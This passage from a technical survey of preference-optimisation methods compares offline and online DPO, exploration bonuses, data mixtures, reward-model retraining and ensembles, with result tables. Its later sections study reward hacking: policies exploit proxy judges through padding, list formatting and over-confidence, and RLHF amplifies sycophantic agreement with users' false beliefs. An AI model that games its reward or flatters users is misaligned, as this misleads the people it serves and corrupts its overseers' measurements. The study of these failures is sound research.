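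A direct comparison of a pessimistic offline loss with online DPO, at equal KL divergence and with the same judge, would be more informative, but none of the five studies reports one. Huang, Liu, Nguyen and Barla, each with colleagues, mainly compare offline losses with one another, and Tajwar and colleagues vary sampling without a pessimistic loss. Researchers could adapt Tang and colleagues' set-up, which has a gold model and a proxy judge. They would train the same starting model with offline χPO, online DPO and online χPO, using several values of $\beta$ for each. Plotting gold win rate against KL divergence would show whether the pessimistic offline loss can match online DPO's peak, and whether combining pessimism with online sampling works better than either alone.

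## Mixing fresh samples with stored or exploratory ones

On-policy samples let a judge correct the policy's frequent mistakes, but they are much less useful for finding good answers that the policy rarely gives. Stored pairs written by other models may contain such answers. Researchers have combined the two kinds of data in several ways, and some have changed the sampler or the loss so that the policy tries unusual answers.

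### A KL penalty from unlabelled samples

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, takes all its preferences from stored pairs. At each update it computes the DPO loss on a batch of these pairs. It also draws a new response to each prompt from the current policy, but no judge labels it. The new responses serve only to estimate the KL divergence, which HyPO adds to the loss:

$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

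The weight $\lambda$ is a setting to tune. The gradient of the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right],$$

so training lowers the probability of a sampled response that has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, in proportion to the log ratio. If the reference policy gives the tornado answer once in 10,000 tries and the current policy gives it once in five, the log ratio is 7.6. The penalty then pushes the answer down strongly as soon as the policy samples it.

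The penalty would push down an excellent new answer just as strongly, because it measures novelty, not quality. In the riddle, the IPO loss fixed only the two-to-one ratio of sponge to pipe. Among policies with that ratio, the one with the lowest KL divergence gives the sponge 43.6%, the pipe 21.8% and the tornado 34.6%. Unlabelled samples therefore rule out the runaway solution, but they leave the tornado slightly above its reference probability of one third, and only a judge could show that it should be lower.

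On the Reddit summaries, Song and colleagues trained each method for one epoch with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the results:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often and drifted less than DPO at both sizes. The gain is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller model's win rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The table has only one DPO setting per model, so DPO with a higher $\beta$ or an earlier checkpoint might have achieved part of the improvement.

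Over five epochs, HyPO also kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model closer to the reference policy than DPO did. Song and colleagues plotted only the KL divergence for this longer run, so it's unclear whether HyPO also prevents the later fall in quality. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09 and scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (30.7% against 28.4%).

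### Good answers that the policy almost never gives

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million samples, and its reward is one point higher than that of every other answer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of this answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so it gives the answer 99.8% of the time. But 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy have only a 2% chance of containing it. If it never appears, the judge can't prefer it, so on-policy DPO has no direct evidence for making it more likely.

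Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call ordinary on-policy sampling *passive exploration* and prove that it can fail in this way. Their example has only two possible responses, and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With one new pair per round, online DPO can stay well short of the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$ but only six at $\beta = 0.05$. The result therefore matters mainly when $\beta$ is very low compared with the range of rewards.

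Their remedy, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. In each round, one response $y$ comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. A judge compares them, the new pair joins all the earlier ones, and training minimises

$$\sum_i -\log \sigma(\beta h_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i).$$

The second sum falls when the reference policy's typical responses become less likely, so minimising it moves probability towards less typical ones. Liu and colleagues' pessimistic method, RPO, uses nearly the same term with the opposite sign. XPO is optimistic in that it treats an unfamiliar response as potentially good until a judge has evaluated it.

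The bonus deliberately uses the freedom that lets offline DPO drift. In the riddle, the DPO loss doesn't penalise moving probability to tornado answers, so even a small $\alpha$ is enough to move it there. The policy then samples tornado answers, a competent judge marks them down, and the new pairs make the loss penalise those answers in the next round.

In theory, the number of pairs XPO needs depends on coverage by the best possible sampling distribution rather than by the reference policy. If there are only two possible responses, sampling each half the time makes the largest coverage ratio 2, however rarely the reference policy produces the better one. The theorem assumes that the judge follows the true Bradley–Terry preferences, that the model can represent the ideal policy and that training finds the exact minimum. The last assumption is hard to meet because the bonus makes the loss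 non-convex. For a language model, most texts that the reference policy rarely produces are nonsense, so exploration is useful only if the model generalises well enough to try plausible ones.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO using Dong and colleagues' models and prompts, over three rounds with two responses per prompt. The comparison run used the same procedure with $\alpha = 0$.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
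|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Without the bonus, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| Without the bonus, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Dong and colleagues' final model | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO led by about 2 points on both chat benchmarks after the third round. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the experiment can't establish that the bonus helps. Dong and colleagues used four times as many generated responses and chose the best and worst for each prompt, which is a simpler way to explore.

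Exploration could raise the best quality a policy can reach, but it doesn't directly prevent over-optimisation. It also pushes the policy towards responses that a learned judge has had little training on. With the small proxy that overrated the tornado answer, XPO would probably find that answer sooner and keep it.

### A sampler with a designed half

Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that avoids poor coverage without a bonus. It draws half of the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that they design before training. They construct this distribution using *optimal design*, a classical statistical method for choosing measurements that make the least certain prediction as certain as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for a model with $d$ features, a suitable choice of measurements can always reduce the largest uncertainty to $d$ in standardised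 units.

Preferences depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt, which complicates the design. For each prompt, Kim and colleagues first find the distribution of responses that gives the best worst-case information about these differences. They then solve a second design problem over all prompts and responses to decide how often to use each prompt. The combined design keeps the largest uncertainty at or below $d^2$.

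In the earlier joke example, only 0.2% of the reference policy's pairs compared an answer with a joke to one without. A design for this single feature would put jokes in half of its answers, so at least a quarter of all pairs from the half-and-half sampler would provide evidence about jokes.

The procedure needs two rounds. The first batch contains enough information about every feature to produce a policy that covers the target well. In the second batch, the half sampled from this policy adds precision about the responses that matter most. Without constants and logarithmic factors, each round needs

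$$n \approx \frac{d R^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs, where $R$ again limits the distance between the starting and target weights and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. The coverage ratio $C$, which can grow exponentially with $R$, no longer appears. But the theorem applies only if $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/d$. With 100 features and $R = 7$, this already means about 49 million pairs per round.

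Computing the design for real prompts would be harder still, because each prompt needs its own solution over every possible response. Standard algorithms can approximate a design quickly when the candidates form a manageable list, but $10^{235}$ texts are too many to list. Kim and colleagues leave open whether some extra structure could avoid solving the problem for each prompt. A neural network's features also change during training, so a design computed at the start could become outdated. And because optimal designs favour extreme combinations of features, the chosen texts might be too strange for any available judge to rate reliably. Kim and colleagues' experiments with summaries and chat used ordinary on-policy sampling, so they did not test the designed half.

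### Equal shares from the policy and other models

A stored dataset written by many different models is a crude but available substitute for a designed distribution. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which engineers sample a batch from the policy before training starts or resumes, have it judged, and mix it with existing pairs. The judge then doesn't have to run during training.

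In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi tested such a mixture on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 Instruct and a fine-tuned model from the Tulu 3 project. They drew responses from the starting model and from a stored dataset with equal probability. Every method trained for one epoch on the same number of pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the name of the stored dataset in each heading.

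| Training | Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DPO, stored responses | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| DPO, starting model's responses | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO, equal mixture | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mixture beat the single sources by an average of 6.0 points for Tulu 3 and 3.0 points for Llama 3.1. HyPO beat DPO on stored pairs in three of the four comparisons, which supports Song and colleagues' results. However, Li and Khashabi never refreshed the starting model's responses, so their experiment compared sources of responses for a fixed dataset. It did not test whether stored pairs still help when new responses are sampled as the policy changes.

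On the AlpacaEval prompts, Llama 3.1 did 5.7 points better in mathematics and 7.0 points better in coding when trained on its own responses than when trained on stored ones, but 2.9 points worse in creative writing and 3.3 points worse in personal recommendations. A correct solution is easy to recognise among a model's own attempts, but creative tasks have many good answers, and a single model may produce only a few kinds of them.

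Outside responses seem to help most when they are both good and different from the policy's own. Li and Khashabi made Llama 3.1's own responses more varied, either by sampling at a higher temperature or by asking the model for a different answer each time. The win rates were 26.2% to 26.9% with temperatures of 1 to 3 and 21.4% with the request for different answers, compared with 29.4% for the mixture, so variety alone doesn't explain the mixture's advantage. A reward model also rated these more varied responses much lower. The mixture improved further when Li and Khashabi kept only the best 40% of the stored pairs.

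*AIR* (2025) reports a test of mixing within pairs, again with the Tulu 3 model. For each prompt, the researchers collected four responses from the model and four from other models, and in every comparison they trained on four pairs with the same spread of quality gaps. Pairing each outside response with one of the model's own raised the average score by 1.38 points over using only outside responses, and by 2.56 points over using only the model's own. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that the useful offline datasets contained responses close to the policy's own.

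Mixing other kinds of pairs can also help. *Olmo 3* combined pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B with pairs judged by a GPT model. Each kind improved a different set of benchmarks, and the gains were complementary. This ablation compared ways of constructing and labelling pairs, so it doesn't isolate the value of the policy's own samples.

Adding more outside models may bring little benefit by itself. In one comparison in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), preference data from one pair of strong and weak models raised the average over seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, while data from several such pairs raised it by 0.79.

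Outside pairs can also be blamed for problems they didn't cause. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Olmo 3's Qwen pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, DPO lowered the model's benchmark accuracy. The same recipe did not lower the accuracy of an ordinary dense model, and DPO on the same pairs worked for the mixture-of-experts model after the engineers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks.

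### When stored pairs work better

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using either stored UltraFeedback responses or new on-policy samples in each round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
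|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| stored | none | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| on-policy | none | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| stored | stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| stored | on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| on-policy | stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| on-policy | on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, on-policy data improved Llama 3 three times as much as stored data did, but it improved Zephyr less than half as much as stored data did. But after a round on stored data, Zephyr gained far more from its own samples. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored data throughout, and on-policy samples could make it worse.

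Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model has learned too little about what the judge prefers, so it benefits from diverse responses. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits more from high-quality ones. They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the stored responses but less diverse. Llama 3's responses raised the untrained Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, while the stored responses raised it by 12.7. Once Zephyr had trained on the stored responses, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points, another round of stored responses added 3.0, and Zephyr's own samples added 12.5.

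The pattern supports the idea of two stages, but the datasets also differed in who wrote them. Sampling could also explain the pattern. If a weak model writes two poor answers, the judge can only choose the less poor one. UltraFeedback supplies better answers from models such as GPT-4, and once Zephyr has learned from them, its own samples are good enough to be worth comparing.

Sun and colleagues propose a *boundary test* to decide which data to use next. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two on-policy responses with each of two stored ones. The model should train on the on-policy responses if they win more than half of all comparisons, and on the stored data otherwise. The printed formula for the score swaps the two counts, as the algorithm and results show. Before training, on-policy responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After one round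 of training on stored data, Zephyr's figure rose to 66%, and on-policy samples became more useful to it, consistent with the test.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B added, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though in four of those 14 the difference was less than one percentage point. In hindsight, the simpler rule of using on-policy data whenever the model's current AlpacaEval win rate is above 15% would have been right in all 15 cases. The boundary test might still be more useful on a new task where no such threshold is known.

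The recommendation was wrong only for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. Its samples won 58% of the comparisons, but stored data then added 8.5 points and on-policy data only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's samples, which won 46% in a separate comparison that corrected for length. The recommendation can therefore depend on how one measures quality.

The theory behind the test also has a weakness. Sun and colleagues first ask whether the policy or the stored data ranks responses more like the judge does. They then assume that each source always assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's, which reduces the question to which source's responses the judge prefers. The final test doesn't measure coverage or diversity, even though diversity defines the first stage. The result also depends on the stored dataset and the judge,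 so the same model can be in different stages when either changes.

Tang and colleagues' experiment with strong pairs is a likely counterexample. Responses from their final online policy would easily have beaten the starting policy's in a boundary test, but training the starting policy on pairs of those responses hardly improved it. Following the test can also lead to a failed run. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with the SLiC loss, Llama 3's on-policy share after a round of stored data was again 66%. A round on the model's own samples then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, while another round of stored data left it at 28.2%.

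These experiments cover two rounds and do not report KL divergence, so they are better evidence about which data improve a model quickly than about which data delay over-optimisation.

### Does a cautious offline stage make online training riskier?

When a model trains on stored pairs first, the value of $\beta$ in that stage determines how far it moves before online training begins. In a workshop paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that a more cautious offline stage (a higher $\beta$) leads to worse reward hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B with offline DPO at three values of $\beta$, then optimised each policy online against the average of three small reward models. Accuracy on school mathematics served as the true reward. Their measure of damage adds up the amounts by which the proxy's relative gain exceeded the gain in accuracy. It was 31 at $\beta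 = 0.31$, 43 at $\beta = 1$ and 146 at $\beta = 2.4$.

The ordering is weak evidence, despite the paper's claim of statistical significance, because three unrelated numbers fall into increasing order one time in six. The three offline policies also had almost identical entropies, 0.81 to 0.82, which counts against the proposed explanation that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied. The derivative in the proof of this step shows entropy rising with $\beta$, although the proposition is that entropy falls.

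The runs also differed in their online stage, because Sahoo and colleagues scaled the online KL penalty with the same $\beta$. For most of the training, the proxy's relative gain was smaller than the gain in accuracy. This is the opposite of reward hacking, but the damage measure counts it as zero. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference between the two gains reached minus three million, probably because the formula divides by a starting score close to zero.

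## The judge as the remaining proxy

On-policy sampling lets a judge compare the responses that the policy currently gives, but it can't make the judge right about them.

### An error that more samples cannot remove

Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, one plain and one padded with harmless repetition. The reference policy gives each of them half the time, and the judge overrates the padded one by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives the padded response with probability

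$$\frac{0.5\, e^{1/0.5}}{0.5\, e^{1/0.5} + 0.5} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 88\%.$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. A judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model prefers the padded response in $\sigma(1) = 73\%$ of comparisons. The DPO loss on those labels is smallest when $\beta h = 1$, which makes the padded response 7.4 times as likely as the plain one. As the policy approaches this point, the share of on-policy pairs that contain both responses falls from 50% to 21%, but the padded response still wins 73% of them, so more samples only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

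In practice the result is often worse, because a reward model used as a judge normally picks the higher-scoring response every time. The padded response then wins every comparison, so DPO pushes its probability towards 100%, while IPO would stop at 73%.

If we add a nonsensical third response that is equally likely at the start, and the judge correctly rates it 3 points below the plain one, offline pairs that compare only the plain and padded responses leave its probability undetermined. Once the policy samples it, the judge gives it a low rating, and the optimum becomes 12% plain, 88% padded and 0.03% nonsense. The padded response still dominates because sampling fills gaps in the data but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

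So far the padding has not lowered quality and has only added a KL divergence of about 0.33. But over-optimisation can happen even with perfect coverage. If the padded response's true reward were 0.5 lower and the judge still rated it 1 higher, the two-response policy's average true reward would fall from −0.25 to −0.44 while the judge's average score rose from 0.5 to 0.88.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict such a loss before training. Engineers draw responses from the reference policy, score each one with both the proxy and a gold signal, and weight each response by $\exp(\text{proxy score}/\beta)$. The weighted average of the gold scores estimates the gold score that exact optimisation against the proxy would achieve, so engineers can compare judges without training a policy on each. In tests with a single reward model, the estimated gain typically settled within 1,000 samples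 per prompt. A low $\beta$ requires more samples, because a few responses with high proxy scores then dominate the average.

### Frozen judges, retrained judges and fresh human labels

Most of the online experiments described so far used a *frozen* judge, either a reward model or a prompted language model, that stays the same throughout training. Tang and colleagues found that the accuracy of such a judge can fall as the policy changes.

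A *retrained* judge is a reward model that engineers train again between rounds on new labels for the latest policy's responses. Retraining can correct the judge's extrapolation errors, provided the new labels come from a more reliable source than the judge. With *fresh human labels*, people compare the new responses and the policy trains directly on their choices, without a reward model, though people's own biases remain.

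Retraining uses human effort more economically, because a thousand new labels can update a reward model, which can then score any number of responses.

### Retraining the reward model over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much retraining the proxy helps. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They trained a new proxy on these labels, always starting from the same pretrained checkpoint, and then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, with proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters. Most configurations had eight random seeds, and one had four.

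The gold model played the part of human labellers, so this is a retrained judge with fresh, error-free labels. The KL penalty was extremely weak (a coefficient of 0.0001), which let the policies drift far enough to over-optimise badly. The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| Part | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | pooling worked best |
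| Reward models | latest; average or lowest score of all so far; one model with averaged weights | little difference with small proxies |
| Starting policy for each round | latest policy; a point between old and new; original fine-tuned model | the original model was the most robust |

After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it became negative. When each round restarted from the original model, all three ways of choosing the data kept the score positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence. The gold score at a given KL divergence rose from round to round, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. For most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed a little over-optimisation after four.

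Average scores don't show all of the remaining mismatch between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions, after scaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions first became more alike, then less alike at high KL divergence. The retrained proxy was accurate for responses close to those in its latest data, but the policy could still produce responses unlike them.

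A proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs did much better than the first proxy, which also had 1,000, so newer responses helped even without more data. Pooling the pairs from all rounds did better still, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200. But the pooled dataset had 4,000 pairs by the fourth round, and there was no proxy trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy for comparison, so the extra data may explain much of pooling's advantage.

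With the larger proxies, averaging all the reward models' scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during training, whereas pooling lengthens only the reward model's own training.

Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. When each round started from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds still did not recover. The KL penalty in these runs measured drift from each round's starting point, so this changing reference may have contributed to the failure.

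Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a fixed distance $d$ in $k$ rounds adds $b\,d \log k$ to the gold score compared with one round. Their formula implies diminishing gains, with a second round adding $0.69\,bd$, a third $0.41\,bd$ and a fourth $0.29\,bd$. But it assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which was the least reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

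### How far this applies to DPO

Wolf and colleagues did not train any policies with DPO, so applying their results to iterative DPO is an inference. It is reasonable for the judge, because a reward model that labels DPO's new pairs is exposed to the same shift in responses. The size of the benefit is harder to predict. PPO uses the size of a reward as well as its rank, so a single absurdly high score can do more damage than one wrong DPO label. The PPO policies also collapsed at a KL divergence of about 200, while the DPO policies in Song and colleagues' summarisation runs reached only 45 to 69.

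Restarting from the original model is harder to transfer to online DPO that has no reward model. After a restart, PPO samples from the reset policy immediately, and the reward model retains information from earlier rounds. Online DPO with a retrained reward model can do the same. Without a reward model, the only way to reuse earlier labels is to train the original model on stored pairs, many of them generated by later policies. Tang and colleagues found that pairs generated by a much stronger policy hardly improved the starting model.

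*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides a little direct evidence on restarts with DPO. It examined whether a model's behavioural traits grow stronger when it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. With DPO, this amplification disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model. The experiment concerned traits rather than quality under a proxy reward, but it also suggests that errors accumulate through successive checkpoints.

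### Answers that grow longer, or shorter

Padding is a problem in iterative DPO. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. The first round used stored answers. In the other two, the latest policy wrote both responses in each pair and a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. By the third round, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 had grown from about 1,400 characters to 5,600, and answers contained meaningless repetition.

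They corrected this by adding a length term to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\alpha = 0.02$. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the extra term is 2, and at $h = 0$ the gradient falls from 50% of its maximum to 12%. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the gradient rises to 88%. The judge's labels stay the same, but the policy learns much less from those that a difference in length could explain.

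| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length term | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The length term kept the final answers to about 2,000 characters and improved every score except the raw win rate, which tends to be higher for long answers. Even with this term, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, while the frozen judge's average score for the training responses rose from −6.57 to −4.31 over the three rounds. Judge error may not be the cause, since Lanchantin and colleagues also saw mathematics performance fall when they trained only on user requests.

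The length term came from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), where it worked well offline. On Anthropic's dialogues, the regularised policy had a higher final win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Online results vary with the strength of the penalty. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened the average answer only from 1,709 to 1,689, and a length term in the loss shortened it to 1,613. Dong and colleagues' penalty cut the length by 42%.

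Newer judges can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length bias in every reward model it tested, but several recent ones penalised long answers and even preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. In a small DPO experiment in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge had preferred the shorter response in 68% of the agreed pairs, and training on 240 pairs cut the median answer from 237 characters to 75. Training only on pairs of nearly equal length still shortened the answers, because the judge also favoured a colloquial style, which tends to be brief. The policy exaggerates whatever length its judge prefers, so length growth is not inherent to DPO.

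Other habits can grow along with length. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on reward-model labels also increased bold text and paragraph breaks. Correcting only one such bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a frozen reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token:

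| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. One plausible reason is that the penalty discouraged careful qualifications, which add length. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the loss, not reinforcement learning itself. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on stored comparisons can reliably distinguish a removed bias from a displaced one. Engineers therefore have to examine the resulting policy's responses and measure more than the feature they meant to correct. The experiment used GRPO, but the proof's assumptions also cover DPO's implicit reward.

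### Policies that judge their own answers

Self-rewarding language models have no separate judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a version for mathematical reasoning. Engineers first fine-tune a model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. They then train it with DPO on pairs of solution steps that it generated and judged itself, and the updated model does both jobs in the next round. The judge changes each round but gets no new outside labels, so an error that affects both its writing and its judging can persist through every round.

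*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, which also serves as the reference. If $\beta = 1$ and training is exact, each round squares the odds between any two responses. A policy that starts out giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40% will give the first 69%, 84% and 96% of the time after one, two and three rounds. If the first answer is correct, the policy becomes more reliable. If the second is correct, its share falls from 40% to 4%, even though every sample was on-policy.

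The same danger appears in reinforcement learning when the policy evaluates its own solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then declined with longer training while the reward kept rising. Replacing the single evaluator with several models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late decline in accuracy.

### Ensembles and shared mistakes

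An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same gold-labelled pairs with different random seeds. They tested combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty on the variance. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

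Using the lowest score or penalising variance entirely prevented over-optimisation when selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their ensembles also had five members. In some ensembles the members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, while in others they also differed in their pretraining seed. On Reddit summaries, picking the best of several samples with a single reward model gave an 85.3% win rate against the starting policy. Ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model reached 87.3%, and those with separately pretrained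 members reached 90%.

Ensembles did not help with mistakes that all their members shared. When the researchers trained a dialogue policy against a separately pretrained ensemble, the share of answers in list format grew to about 50%, although lists made up only 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. Ensembles may have worked better for Coste and colleagues because the gold labels and random flips in that study contained few systematic errors for all five proxies to learn.

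To illustrate the difference, the table shows the padded response's optimal probability at $\beta = 0.5$ under each of five hypothetical judges. All five rate the plain response 0. The column headings give their ratings of the padded response, whose true reward is also 0.

| Rule for combining scores | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4, 1.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 88% | 88% |
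| Average minus half the variance | 38% | 84% | 88% |
| Lowest | 12% | 60% | 88% |

Averaging gives the right answer only when the errors cancel. Taking the lowest score limits a shared bias if its size varies between judges, but it also penalises good responses when the errors are random. If all five judges have the same error, no rule for combining their scores removes it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an averaged ensemble grows, the policy's expected gold reward approaches what training on the judges' underlying average score would give, including any bias they share, and that the remaining difference shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ judges.

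Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges do no harm by overrating every response to a prompt by the same amount, since this leaves the order of the responses unchanged. A shared preference for lists or padding does change the order, and measuring disagreement between the judges can't detect it.

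### The limits of human labels and exact checkers

Retraining a reward model on fresh human labels brings it closer to what people choose, but those choices are sometimes bad. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user states a false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, which rules out missing data and poor training as causes of sycophancy. If labellers' choices favour agreement over correction on average, measured in log-odds, the learned reward does too, and optimising the policy against that reward makes it agree more often, at least when the optimisation is mild.

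A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose labellers prefer a response that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it in 60% of comparisons, and that the responses are otherwise equivalent. The reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by 58, so a model that agreed with false beliefs 10% of the time ends up doing so 86% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same people would not change this.

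Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have this bias by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many factual questions. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and correction more common on the rest. Subtracting a penalty for agreement would counter the bias in theory, but it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy could learn to exploit.

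An exact checker avoids both human bias and a learned reward model. If a plain and a padded solution are both correct, they tie and form no training pair, so the label doesn't reward padding. The checker also doesn't become less accurate just because the policy's writing style changes.

This protection covers only what the checker tests. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every unit test but fail on an input the tests omit. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in such a reward a specification failure, because a properly specified checker would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

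Features that the checker does not test can also change indirectly. If a policy's long solutions are right 60% of the time and its short ones 50%, the long solution is preferred in 60% of the long-short pairs where exactly one is right. Training may then favour length even where it adds nothing. Open-ended requests usually have no exact checker.

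## A fixed or a moving reference policy

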